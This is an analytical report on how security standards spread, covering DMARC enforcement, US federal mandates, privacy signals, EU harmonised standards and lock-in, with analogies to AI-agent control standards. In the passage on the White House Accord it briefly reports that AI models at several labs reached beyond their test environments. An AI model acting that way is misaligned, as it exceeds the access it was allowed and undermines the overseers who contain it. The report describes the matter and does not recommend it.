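The most common record, published by 58,064 domains, consists of the version label and p=none. Another 32,682 domains publish the same text without the final semicolon. Together these make up a fifth of all records and more than a third of those that don't enforce. Neither version contains an address for reports, so the domains' owners are not monitoring anything through DMARC. Berezin thinks people copied them from a template to satisfy a checklist and never looked at them again.

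The enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before his snapshot, but this could have happened without anyone weakening a policy. If the number of enforcing domains had stayed the same, about 4,300 new records without enforcement would have produced the whole fall. Turnover in the list of popular sites could also have contributed.

Most of the limitations Berezin describes affect his figures for mail hosting more than his DMARC count. For example, he cannot identify a provider when a customer gives the provider's mail servers its own names. The Tranco list also leans towards American and European sites. In May 2026, Herr and Levine changed the DMARC standard, replacing the setting that limited a policy to a percentage of messages with a test flag, which asks receivers to apply a policy one step weaker than the published one. Berezin reads the percentage but does not mention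 the flag, so his method could count some domains as enforcing when they are only testing, though few domains can have used the flag by July.

DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) gives lower figures than Berezin's because it covers far more domains. DMARCguard scanned the full Tranco list of about 5.5 million domains on 27 February 2026, while Berezin used only the top million. Less popular sites are less likely to have a DMARC record, and their owners are somewhat less likely to enforce it. Valimail's *The State of DMARC in 2026* (2026) gives much higher figures for thousands of company domains in selected industries.

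| Dataset | Domains that publish DMARC | Enforcing, as a share of publishers | Enforcing, as a share of all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berezin, top million, July 2026 | 45.8% | 46.9% | 21.5% |
| DMARCguard, 5.5 million, February 2026 | 30.4% | 42.0% | 12.8% |
| Valimail, company domains, end of 2025 | 78% | 54% | 42% |

DMARCguard reports that 42% of domains that publish a DMARC policy enforce it. Valimail also reports 42%, but as a share of all the domains it tracks. As a share of those with a policy, its figure would be 54%. By either estimate, a large share of domains with a DMARC policy do not use it to have forged email refused.

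### Do adopters stop at the bar?

Sceptics infer that adopters do what the gatekeeper checks for and then stop. Berezin concludes this from his data. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* also supports this, reporting that the vast majority of domains that joined in the 2024 surge had stayed at p=none. dmarcian, which sells DMARC services, expects them to remain there until Google or Yahoo asks for more. Sceptics can also point to a US federal order that required p=reject. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), the order raised adoption among the agencies it covered from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months.

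Rewards for enforcing DMARC have had little effect on most domain owners. Gmail, Yahoo and Apple Mail can show a sender's logo beside its messages under a standard called BIMI, but only if the domain has a DMARC policy of quarantine or reject. DMARCguard found BIMI records on only 0.4% of domains, compared with the 12.8% that enforce DMARC. Gmail also requires a special certificate for the logo, so the extra work may be part of the reason.

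However, the longer history doesn't fit the idea that forcing caused the gap. In 2017, about 22% of the top-million domains that published a DMARC policy enforced it, compared with Berezin's 46.9% in 2026. Published policies grew tenfold and enforcing domains about twentyfold, even though the gatekeepers never asked for enforcement. Much of the rise in the enforcing share may have come before the rules. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that 48.3% of domains with a DMARC record used quarantine or reject. It covered a different, broader set of domains, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the share had stopped rising by the time the surge brought in owners with less interest in email security.

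Some organisations did go beyond the minimum after the rules. Red Sift checked small samples of large public companies in January and December 2024. The share with p=reject rose from 35.8% to 51% in Germany and from 30.9% to 46.4% in Spain. Among the companies Valimail tracks, the share of domains at enforcement rose from about 35% to 42% during 2025, though Valimail saw no sharp jump after Microsoft's rules or Gmail's stricter rejections. Financial firms reached 59.2%, while arts and recreation companies reached 31.6%. Criminals have more to gain by impersonating a bank than an arts or recreation company, so this gap is roughly what one would expect if owners enforce DMARC for their own benefit.

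The sceptics are therefore right about the owners who acted only because of the rules, but wrong if they think the rules prevented anything better. Without the rules, many owners with a bare p=none record would probably have had no record at all. The harm, if any, is that organisations now count as having DMARC even though anyone can still impersonate them. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 31% had p=none and another 29% had no DMARC record. An auditor who checked only whether a record existed would have passed the first group.

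### Google's evidence of benefit

The providers can reply that they wanted bulk mail to be authenticated and never needed domain owners to publish strict policies. The rules did well on that measure. According to figures Google gave *Forbes* in October 2024, cited by Valimail, Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders were following good security practices. An earlier, simpler rule had also worked. Kumaran wrote that after Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, its users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages.

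If the 65% and the 265 billion refer to the same period, Gmail would otherwise have received about 408 billion unauthenticated messages and still received about 143 billion. That is a large improvement, but an unauthenticated message is not necessarily forged. When a shop starts signing its newsletter, the count falls even though no fraud has been stopped. A simple count of unauthenticated mail might also have missed the forged bank message, which passed both SPF and DKIM for the forger's own domain.

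Authentication still helps indirectly. Once most legitimate bulk mail passes, a filter can treat failing messages more harshly with less risk of a mistake. The alignment rule may also provide some of the protection that domain owners have declined to request. If the bank is a bulk sender, a forgery in its name breaks the rule, and Gmail could refuse it despite the bank's p=none policy. It is unclear how often this happens, because Google tells senders that the domain's own policy generally determines what happens to messages that fail DMARC.

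Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* comes closest to measuring harm. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than in the same period a year earlier. Google credited several new security features, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the sender rules, but it makes it hard to argue that users got no protection.

### Monitoring, mailing lists and forwarding

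Defenders of p=none also point out that owners are supposed to start there while they monitor their mail. Large organisations send mail from many systems, including payroll services and marketing firms that the IT department may not know about, so monitoring can take many months.

Many owners appear to be in this stage. At the end of 2025, 25.2% of the company domains Valimail tracked collected reports without enforcing, while 10.8% had p=none and no reports. So about 70% of the domains with a valid but unenforced policy could be monitoring, though the figures don't show whether their owners read the reports. One reader of Berezin's article, who runs mail servers for his family, wrote that he had considered moving to quarantine but had no system for processing the reports and feared that a stricter policy would make his delivery problems worse. Berezin replied that the move was safer than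 it felt and suggested starting with a quarter of failing messages.

The argument weakens with time, because an owner who published p=none in February 2024 has now had almost three years to move to a stricter policy. The argument never applied to the roughly 90,000 domains with the bare record, since their owners don't ask for reports.

Strict policies can also block genuine mail that takes an indirect route. *Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Martin, Lear and colleagues, 2016) documented this for the IETF. If a customer's university address forwards the bank's messages to another mailbox, they arrive from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's SPF list. If the bank signs its messages with DKIM, they usually still pass, because the signature usually survives forwarding. Mailing lists cause more trouble because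 they often add a footer or change the subject line, which breaks the signature as well.

Suppose Ana works for a company that publishes p=reject, and she posts to a mailing list that Ben reads. The list adds a footer and forwards her message under her address, so the message fails DMARC and Ben's provider rejects it. After a few rejections, the list's software marks Ben's mailbox as defunct, and he loses his subscription because of a policy that Ana's employer chose.

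Herr and Levine therefore say that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish p=reject. Owners who still want to should first spend at least a month at p=none, then an equally long period at p=quarantine, and compare the results. Herr and Levine also say that receivers must not refuse a message solely because of a p=reject policy. Without other evidence, receivers should treat the policy as p=quarantine. Herr and Levine admit that few receivers follow this advice. Mailing list software has instead adopted workarounds, such as replacing the author's address with the list's own.

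Universities run many mailing lists and forward mail for former students. DMARCguard found a DMARC record on 84% of .edu domains, but only about 18% of all .edu domains had p=reject, compared with 33% of .gov domains. DMARCguard attributes the low enforcement partly to alumni forwarding.

This may be one reason Google has not demanded a stricter minimum. Requiring p=reject from every bulk sender would contradict the standard for any company whose staff use mailing lists. Google could require strict policies only on domains used solely for newsletters and receipts. It could also ask for p=quarantine, but even that can send mailing list messages to spam. Google exempts forwarded and mailing list messages from its alignment rule, and it considers alignment with both SPF and DKIM the likely next step.

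Mailing lists don't explain the whole gap. A domain that sends only receipts has no users who post to lists, and a domain that sends no mail could publish p=reject without risk of blocking legitimate mail.

### Two providers

Google can impose these rules because few shops or newsletters could do without Gmail's more than 2.5 billion users. The rules cover only personal Gmail accounts, and Microsoft's only its consumer services, but both companies also host mail for organisations. Berezin found that Google Workspace handles incoming mail for 21.8% of the popular domains that accept mail, and Microsoft 365 for 16.8%. The next largest provider he could identify has 1.9%. If Google and Microsoft extended their rules to these customers, senders would find it even harder to refuse.

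The rules may also strengthen Google and Microsoft, the two companies that benefit most from concentration in email. Someone who runs a mail server has to maintain SPF, DKIM and other settings, and sort out any rejections without much help. Paying Google or Microsoft to host the mail removes much of this work. Berezin argues that each operator who stops running a server makes it harder for the rest to continue, because filters and procedures are increasingly designed around the largest providers.

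But the move to large hosts began long before the rules. The share of popular mail-accepting domains that ran their own servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google and Microsoft's combined share was about 24% in November 2019, on a slightly looser definition, and has grown by roughly two percentage points a year since. These figures don't show that growth sped up after February 2024, so the rules are at most one cause among several. Concentration also creates a risk unrelated to forgery, because an outage or a mistaken filter at either company now affects a large part of the world's email at once.

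### Policy files that block nothing

For AI agents, the equivalent of a bare p=none record would be a policy file that never stops an action. Under Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a company could load a valid file in which every rule returns "allow" or "warn". Under the Agent Control Standard, it could run a Guardian Agent that approves everything. Either way, it could truthfully tell a customer that it had adopted the standard.

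Suppose a marketplace required every AI agent it listed to have a policy file. If agent developers behaved like domain owners, the number of files would jump within months. Many would be copies of a sample from the documentation, and a large share would still block nothing two years later. A sample file that blocked a few obviously dangerous actions might therefore do more good than a long guide to writing strict rules.

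Starting with "warn" would be sensible, since a company needs to learn which harmless actions a rule would stop. Companies also have more reason than many domain owners to move from warning to blocking, because a leaked pricing plan hurts the company that failed to block the leak. Differences in DMARC enforcement between industries suggest that banks and others with a lot to lose would turn on blocking first, whatever the marketplace required.

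Gmail had the most success with the rules it could check on every incoming message. A bank could similarly check a credential on each request from an outside agent and refuse any request without one, but it would have much less control over what the agent did elsewhere. On this view, gatekeepers are more likely to effectively enforce agent identity than runtime controls inside other companies.

Agent identity could still have a version of the mailing list problem. An agent maker might announce that all its agents carry its credential, and one of them, acting for a customer, might then hand a payment to another company's agent. The bank would receive a request on the customer's behalf from an agent with a different credential, or none. If the bank refuses, it may block a genuine payment, and the maker will have a reason to weaken its announcement. A token that names both the customer and the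 agent acting for them could prevent this, but only if every agent that passes the request on preserves that information.

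## The view that law and procurement decide

Cases such as the US government's DMARC order support the view that a voluntary standard is widely adopted when a regulator, a large buyer or an industry body attaches a consequence to ignoring it. In 2017 the government ordered its agencies to use p=reject, the DMARC policy that asks receivers to reject forged mail. About 4% of federal domains blocked forged mail at the time, and a year later at least half complied with the order. When Google and Yahoo later began to require a DMARC policy from bulk senders, they accepted p=none, which doesn't ask receivers to block anything, and most of the new adopters published that. A government can demand more than a browser maker or mailbox provider can, because the organisations it binds can't move to a more lenient competitor.

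| Route | Who imposes it | What a non-adopter risks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mandate | A government, on bodies it runs or regulates | An order, a fine or public embarrassment |
| Procurement condition | A large buyer | Losing the sale |
| Contract rule | An industry body | Fees, or exclusion from a shared service |
| Presumption of compliance | A legislator | Having to prove compliance some other way |

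Under a presumption of compliance, the law sets a broad duty, such as making a product secure, and a firm that follows a named technical standard counts as having met it. The standard stays voluntary, but ignoring it means more work and more legal risk.

### The 2017 order to federal agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01 on 16 October 2017. It applied to executive branch agencies, but exempted national security systems and some military systems. *BOD 18-01* gave each agency 30 days to submit a plan, 90 days to publish a DMARC policy of at least p=none on all its main domains, and a year to move them to p=reject. Agencies also had to name an address for reports from the start, which ruled out the bare p=none record that many domain owners later copied from a template. DHS scanned the domains itself and required a progress report every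 30 days.

Publication rose quickly. The security firm Agari found DMARC in use at 34% of agencies in November 2017, 47% in December and 81% in a later count, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*. Several vendors measured compliance around the deadline. The starting figures are Valimail's, as reported in MediaPost's *Half of All Federal Agencies Are Ready for DMARC*, and the later ones come from Valimail's *Half of Federal Agencies On Track With DHS Email Requirement* (2018), Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* and Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline*.

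| Date | Domains counted | Any DMARC record | Strict policy or full compliance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | – | 18.5% | 4% | MediaPost |
| 9 October 2018 | 1,315 | 75% | 50% | Valimail |
| 15 October 2018 | 1,144 | 85% | 74% | Fortra |
| 16 October 2018 | 1,311 | 74% | 60.5% | Proofpoint |

The last two counts probably differ mostly because they cover different numbers of domains. If none of the roughly 170 domains missing from Fortra's list had a strict policy, Fortra's figure would fall from 74% to 65%. Proofpoint also checked for SPF, another of the order's requirements.

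Agencies dealt with the easy domains first. Earlier in 2018, Agari had found p=reject on 52% of federal domains, but MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC* reports that 66% of those were "defensive" domains, which sent no email and so had no legitimate mail that the policy could block. The day before the deadline, 278 domains still had no policy or only p=none, and Fortra classed only 28 of them as defensive, so most of the remaining work was on domains that people used for mail.

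Agencies that missed the deadline seem to have faced few consequences. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *DHS must hold agencies accountable for failure to comply with email security* pointed out that 13 of the 25 domains tested at the Executive Office of the President had no DMARC, and called for consequences. *The Coverage Gap* reported that adoption among the covered agencies still eventually passed 91%. Regular scans and the prospect of being listed as laggards may have been enough to bring about compliance, at least for organisations that answer to the same government.

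The rise is hard to attribute to anything but the order, because nothing similar happened elsewhere. In 2018, Agari found that 67% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had no DMARC policy. Many .gov domains belong to state and local governments, which the order does not bind, and DMARCguard's 2026 scan found p=reject on only a third of all .gov domains. In *Enhanced Email and Web Security*, CISA, the DHS agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, later rewrote the order's steps as advice for everyone else, but advice to the private sector has had no visible effect of the same size.

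The order also covered websites. The White House had told agencies in 2015 to move all public sites to HTTPS, and DHS believed this had put the government ahead of the private sector. But agencies had not finished, so the 2017 order gave them another 120 days. They also had to turn on HSTS, a setting that makes browsers always use HTTPS for a site and stops visitors from clicking past certificate warnings. By then, the .gov registry had begun adding new federal domains to a list built into browsers. Browsers open sites on that list only over HTTPS, so an agency with a new domain had to support HTTPS for its site to load.

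### Signing .gov

An earlier order had produced high adoption inside the government and almost none outside it. In August 2008, weeks after the researcher Dan Kaminsky publicised a practical way to plant false records in the domain name system, the White House budget office told agencies to adopt DNSSEC. The order required the registry to sign .gov by January 2009 and agencies to sign their own domains by the end of that year. The registry finished about a month late, but only about a fifth of agencies had signed by their deadline, according to Secure64, a company that sold DNSSEC products.

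They caught up over several years. In 2017, the Internet Society reported that 93% of top government agencies had adopted DNSSEC, citing the Online Trust Alliance, an industry group that audited websites. That figure leaves out less prominent agencies, but it is far above the 7% of domains worldwide that had a secure delegation in 2025.

Ozment and Schechter had hoped that such a partial mandate would help spread DNSSEC to everyone who stood to benefit. The government had too few domains for that. There are now about 121,000 .com names for each of the 1,315 federal domains Valimail counted. The order also made agencies sign their records but could not make the world's network operators check the signatures. An operator who did check could suffer for an agency's mistake, as happened with nasa.gov.

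### Buyers and card networks

A government can also use its spending to influence firms it doesn't regulate. The US tried this from 1990, when it required federal agencies buying network equipment to specify OSI, a family of protocols that competed with the internet's. Agencies could comply by buying products that supported OSI and then running the internet's protocols on them. The government dropped the requirement in 1995, after the internet's protocols had won. A procurement condition reliably gets a feature into products, because suppliers want the sale, but the buyer still has to switch it on.

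Private buyers impose conditions too. Many companies ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's security controls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a new service that combines this examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. Still, if large customers began to ask for such a certificate, agent makers would have a reason to get one even without a change in the law.

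Visa and Mastercard had more power over shops than a buyer who can only refuse to purchase. A shop accepts their cards through a bank, and its contract with the bank requires it to follow the networks' rules. A shop that breaks them risks extra fees and eventually losing the ability to take cards, which few online shops could survive. In 2004 the two networks and other card companies merged their separate security programmes into a single rulebook, PCI DSS. The requirement to use HTTPS for payments got merchants to adopt it, but few other websites had done so even by 2006.

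Forcing more shops to follow the card networks' rule would probably not have led blogs to encrypt, since a blog gained nothing when a shop encrypted its payment page. Many shops left their own catalogue pages unencrypted because the rule concerned card numbers. The card networks did help the rest of the web indirectly, since merchants who bought certificates supported a market for them and gave browser makers a reason to maintain HTTPS.

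### Standards that count as proof

The European Union has used presumptions of compliance for product safety since the 1980s. The European Commission asks the official standards bodies to write a "harmonised" standard. Once the Commission lists that standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it can presume that the product meets the corresponding legal requirements.

The EU's security rules for wireless devices show how strongly law can lead manufacturers to adopt a standard, and how this can fail. The rules were to apply from August 2024 to products such as connected toys and home routers, but the Commission postponed them by a year because the standards were not ready. It listed the new standard, EN 18031, on 30 January 2025, six months before the rules took effect. A manufacturer who applied it in full could certify its own product, while anyone else needed an outside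 assessor. This large saving gave manufacturers a strong reason to choose EN 18031 over other standards. However, the Commission does not presume that a device complies with the rules if its user can go without a password, even though the standard allows this.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two browser privacy signals, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, come close to a natural experiment on the effect of law. Each is one short line that the browser sends with every request, asking the site to limit tracking. Sites can easily read either signal, and nothing breaks if they ignore it.

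Firefox introduced Do Not Track in 2011, after the US Federal Trade Commission had backed the idea, and by the end of 2012 every major browser offered it. Few large sites honoured the signal, though Pinterest and Medium did, as did Twitter until 2017. A 2013 California law only required sites to disclose how they responded to it, so a site could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it ignored the signal. The W3C group in charge closed in January 2019 without making Do Not Track a standard, because too few companies used it.

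Browser makers, publishers and privacy researchers launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020. California already gave its residents the right to tell a company not to sell their data, and since that August its regulations had required companies to treat a browser signal as a valid request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's claims that it had ignored such signals, among other violations. Colorado has required companies to honour Global Privacy Control since July 2024, and several other states have similar rules. Another California law will require browser makers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

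| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2011 | 2020 |
| Request | Do not track me | Do not sell or share my data |
| A site's duty in California | Disclose how it responds | Treat the signal as a legal opt-out |
| Early browser support | All major browsers | Mainly Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo |

Global Privacy Control, which has legal force, did better than Do Not Track despite starting with fewer browsers, but the law was not the only difference between them. The W3C group working on Do Not Track argued for years about what "tracking" meant, whereas California's legislature had defined a sale of data before Global Privacy Control existed. Microsoft turned Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer in 2012, and advertisers used this to argue that the signal no longer expressed a user's choice. Global Privacy Control is also less restrictive, because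 a site may keep collecting data for its own use. And by 2020 many sites had consent software from outside suppliers, who could add support for all their customers at once. Privacy laws had created much of the demand for that software, so this difference is partly legal too.

Global Privacy Control offers a cleaner comparison. Many companies promise in their privacy notices to honour the signal only for residents of states that require it. Visitors from other states use the same site and software and send the same signal. Only the legal duty differs, so for these companies, at least, the law clearly decides whether they honour the signal.

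Legal force has still not produced full compliance. Sebastian Zimmeck, one of the signal's designers, and his students at Wesleyan University tested thousands of sites from California in 2023 and 2024. Fewer than half of the sites they could assess fully opted the visitor out. A regulator can pursue only a few companies a year, and a visitor can't easily see whether a site has sold their data.

### What governments now ask of agent makers

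Nobody has yet put comparable legal force behind an open standard for runtime control. But governments have started to ask for some of the functions that agent-control standards cover, and each of the three main efforts takes a different route.

The US standards agency, NIST, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: industry-led standards with US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST does not regulate companies, so the initiative imposes no requirements. NIST was still asking companies which standards suited agents and how much support they saw for MCP in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the same month.

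NIST had formed some preferences by August. *Back to the Future*, by two NIST engineers, recommended building on OAuth 2.0 and on SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each running program its own verifiable identity. It also pointed to newer extensions for preserving the limits on an agent's authority as it hands work to other agents, including Transaction Tokens and the extension behind Okta's Cross App Access. It mentioned AuthZEN, a standard way for software to get permission decisions from an outside system. It named neither the Agent Control Standard nor Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, although both had been public for more than two months. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

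These posts are advice, but NIST's advice can become a requirement for selling to the government. Federal agencies must choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, and federal cloud suppliers use it too. NIST is preparing versions of the catalogue for particular uses of AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. If agencies required those controls in the agents they buy, companies such as Microsoft and Google would have to supply them, and would probably offer the same product to other customers.

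In Europe, the AI Act uses the presumption of compliance. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These systems must record events automatically and allow a person to intervene or stop them. An agent that shortlists applicants would need both. The Act leaves details such as the log format and the way to stop an agent to harmonised standards.

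In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas, including record-keeping and human oversight, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without the standards. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The request and the Act are both older than the two runtime standards, so neither mentions them. To benefit from the presumption, supporters of either project would have to get their work into a European standard, a process that takes years and is open mainly to national delegations.

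The White House has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The controls should, among other things, keep models from breaking into technical systems or using them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which a model reached beyond its test environment. The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

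It originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are also to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

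| Effort | Legal force | Relevant controls | Open agent standards named |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's initiative | None by itself | Identity and authorisation | OAuth and its extensions, SPIFFE, AuthZEN, MCP |
| EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems once its duties apply | Logging, oversight, stopping | None |
| White House Accord | None | Monitoring, access to outside systems, audit | None in the published commitments |

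Identity therefore has the best chance of official backing, since NIST has already said which protocols it prefers. That helps mainly with agents inside companies. The NIST engineers concede that businesses have little control over the identity of a consumer's agent, and may not even recognise it as an agent if the customer has given it their password. Logging could benefit from the AI Act if the European standards prove compatible with formats such as OpenTelemetry. Runtime control has the weakest prospects on this view. The Accord's signatories, which do not include Microsoft, could adopt the Agent Control Standard or Microsoft's specification to help meet their promise, but they could equally use private tools.

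### Checklists, borders and speed

A common objection to mandates is that people comply with whatever the authorities measure. The 2017 order partly supports this objection. The inspector general of NARA, the US National Archives, examined the agency's scores of 94% for websites and 73% for email in June 2018. The scores left out websites that outside companies ran and email that vendors sent for the agency, so NARA did not know whether it fully complied. A mandate's target can also be too narrow. Small Wars Journal's *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace* argues that attackers routinely get around DMARC, so the mandate does not solve phishing.

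The second complaint is too demanding, since the order was meant to stop people from forging government domains. As for the first, a narrow measure can still be good. DHS required p=reject, and an agency that published it gave receivers a real reason to refuse forged mail. The objection is much stronger against the Accord. Desai points out that the Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and announce a favourable result. Her proposed remedies (minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and a clear statement of what the audit left out) would bring work to firms like hers, but they are also standard in financial auditing.

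Governments may also require different standards. Agents work across borders, so a developer could face one standard for logs in Europe, another in the United States and a third in China. NIST's announcement makes this more likely by presenting agent standards partly as a means of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier." But different laws can accept the same technical standard. California and Colorado have separate privacy statutes, yet both accept Global Privacy Control, so a company can build support for it once. This was possible because a usable open signal existed when the states wrote their rules. If the two runtime standards keep competing, regulators will have no obvious choice.

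Law is also slow, and AI agents change quickly. The AI Act set dates for duties before anyone had written their technical details. Regulators can also demand changes too quickly. The 2017 order gave agencies until February 2018 to stop using 3DES, an outdated cipher, on their mail servers. In September 2018, DHS's *Temporary Policy Exception for BOD 18-01* suspended the requirement after agencies and suppliers reported a significant constraint. Private rule-makers have the same problem. In 2015 the card industry told merchants to stop using an old version of TLS by June 2016, then gave them two more years.

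One reply is that a legislator can require a function without specifying the technology. A rule could require companies to be able to block an agent's action before it happens, without naming a message format. That would avoid writing an unfinished design into law, which is a serious risk while both runtime standards are early versions. But a company could comply using its own platform's hooks. The law would then spread runtime control without promoting either open standard, unless regulators also agreed to accept one of them as proof of compliance.

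## The view that early standards lock in bad designs

A voluntary standard, like a law, can commit people to an unfinished design. When a technology is changing fast, the first standard to spread may suit only its early form, and every product built on that standard makes it more expensive to replace. Economists call it lock-in when a design stays in use because replacing it costs more than keeping it, even though a better one exists. Anyone worried about lock-in might be glad that companies have been slow to adopt the agent standards of 2026, since fast adoption could have spread a bad design.

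### How a small lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out the standard model of lock-in, which became famous through a revised version in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time in random order. Each person picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it.

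In *Path Dependence*, Puffert gives numbers adapted from the 1989 article. People choose between technologies A and B, and at the start each person values the one they prefer at 10 and the other at 8. Each technology gains one point for every ten people who have adopted it. At first everyone follows their own taste, so the lead moves back and forth as in a series of coin tosses. Suppose A happens to reach 80 users when B has 59. Someone who prefers B now values B at 15.9 and A at 16, so they choose A, and so does everyone after them.

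Any lead of more than 20 users makes the outcome permanent. With fair coin tosses, it takes an average of 441 tosses for one side to get 21 ahead, which would be a split of 231 to 210. The winner can have only about 52% of the users when the outcome becomes permanent. Even someone who knew everybody's preferences couldn't have predicted which technology would win.

In that example, neither technology is better overall. Arthur's other example gives everyone the same taste but lets B improve faster.

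| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next person | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next person | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. That makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, the next person gets 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if the first 90 had chosen that instead. A subsidy of just over 6 would have persuaded the first person to choose B, but after 90 people have chosen A, persuading the next person takes just over 15. Arthur concluded that small subsidies have no effect after lock-in, while a large one may swing the whole market the other way.

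### The dispute over QWERTY

The economist Paul David popularised the idea in 1985 with the history of the typewriter keyboard. In his account, which Puffert summarises, the makers of an early typewriter arranged the keys partly to stop its mechanism from jamming. That mechanism soon disappeared, but typing schools had first taught eight-finger typing on QWERTY keyboards. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. David believed that the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was better and that QWERTY's lead had prevented its adoption.

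Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The experiments behind the strongest claims for Dvorak were dubious, and ergonomic studies gave it an advantage of 2–6% at most. In 1995 they also criticised the theory, arguing that people can often see that one option will turn out better, and can coordinate. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned B could sell it at a loss to the first 30 customers and recover the money later. If nobody finds this worthwhile, switching would probably cost more than it gained, and keeping the old design is the efficient choice. Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had demonstrated a real case of harmful lock-in that someone could have profitably corrected.

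Puffert replied that the interesting cases are those where people lack this foresight, so one design wins before anybody knows how good the other would have been. He also noted that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about the typing schools.

Their criticism of the keyboard story is convincing, but their general argument is weaker for open security standards. Nobody owns an open standard, so nobody can sell it at a loss and raise the price later, although large companies sometimes pay for its development because they benefit indirectly. It is also unusually hard to predict how well a security design will work before it is popular enough to attract attackers.

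### WEP and the cost of a broken design

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the encryption method in the original 1997 Wi-Fi standard. It spread widely even though, as Thaler and Aboba point out, it was poorly designed and depended on a cipher with no open specification. It had no competitor, and the owner of any wireless network could switch it on without waiting for others.

WEP combined the network's secret key with a 24-bit number that changed from one packet of data to the next. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, so a busy network soon had to reuse them. Some of them also leaked information about the key. In 2001 cryptographers published a way to work out the key by listening to enough traffic. By 2007 others could do it in under a minute.

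The Wi-Fi industry introduced a stopgap in 2003 that ran on much of the existing equipment. The full replacement, WPA2, followed in 2004, three years after WEP was broken, but it often required new hardware. The payment card industry let shops keep their existing WEP networks until the end of June 2010, six years after WPA2 was introduced.

Thaler and Aboba point out that the wider Wi-Fi standard made even this possible, because it allowed engineers to add a new method beside WEP, which had no room for a repair. They contrast this with some early online games that became popular and then failed because their designs could not keep out cheats.

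WEP is good evidence that a bad security design can stay in use after people discover its flaws, but weaker evidence that the industry should have waited. Without WEP, most wireless networks of the time would presumably have had no encryption and been even easier to attack. The worst-off owners were those who would have taken other precautions if they had not believed WEP was protecting them.

### TLS 1.3 and the use of random values

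A standard can also become hard to change because other people's equipment fails when it encounters a new version. When a browser opens an HTTPS connection, it sends the number of the newest TLS version it supports. A server that supports only older versions should reply with the newest one it has. In practice, some servers and many devices along the route, such as company firewalls and web filters, dropped any connection with a version number they did not recognise. Their makers had tested them only with the versions that existed at the time.

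This became a serious problem for TLS 1.3. In early 2017 Google had to pause a trial in Chrome because a common brand of web filter broke the connections. The designers eventually disguised TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field and lists the versions it supports in an extension, a part of the message that older software ignores. The server's reply also looks like a resumed TLS 1.2 session. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, about four years after work began, and the original version field no longer has any real use.

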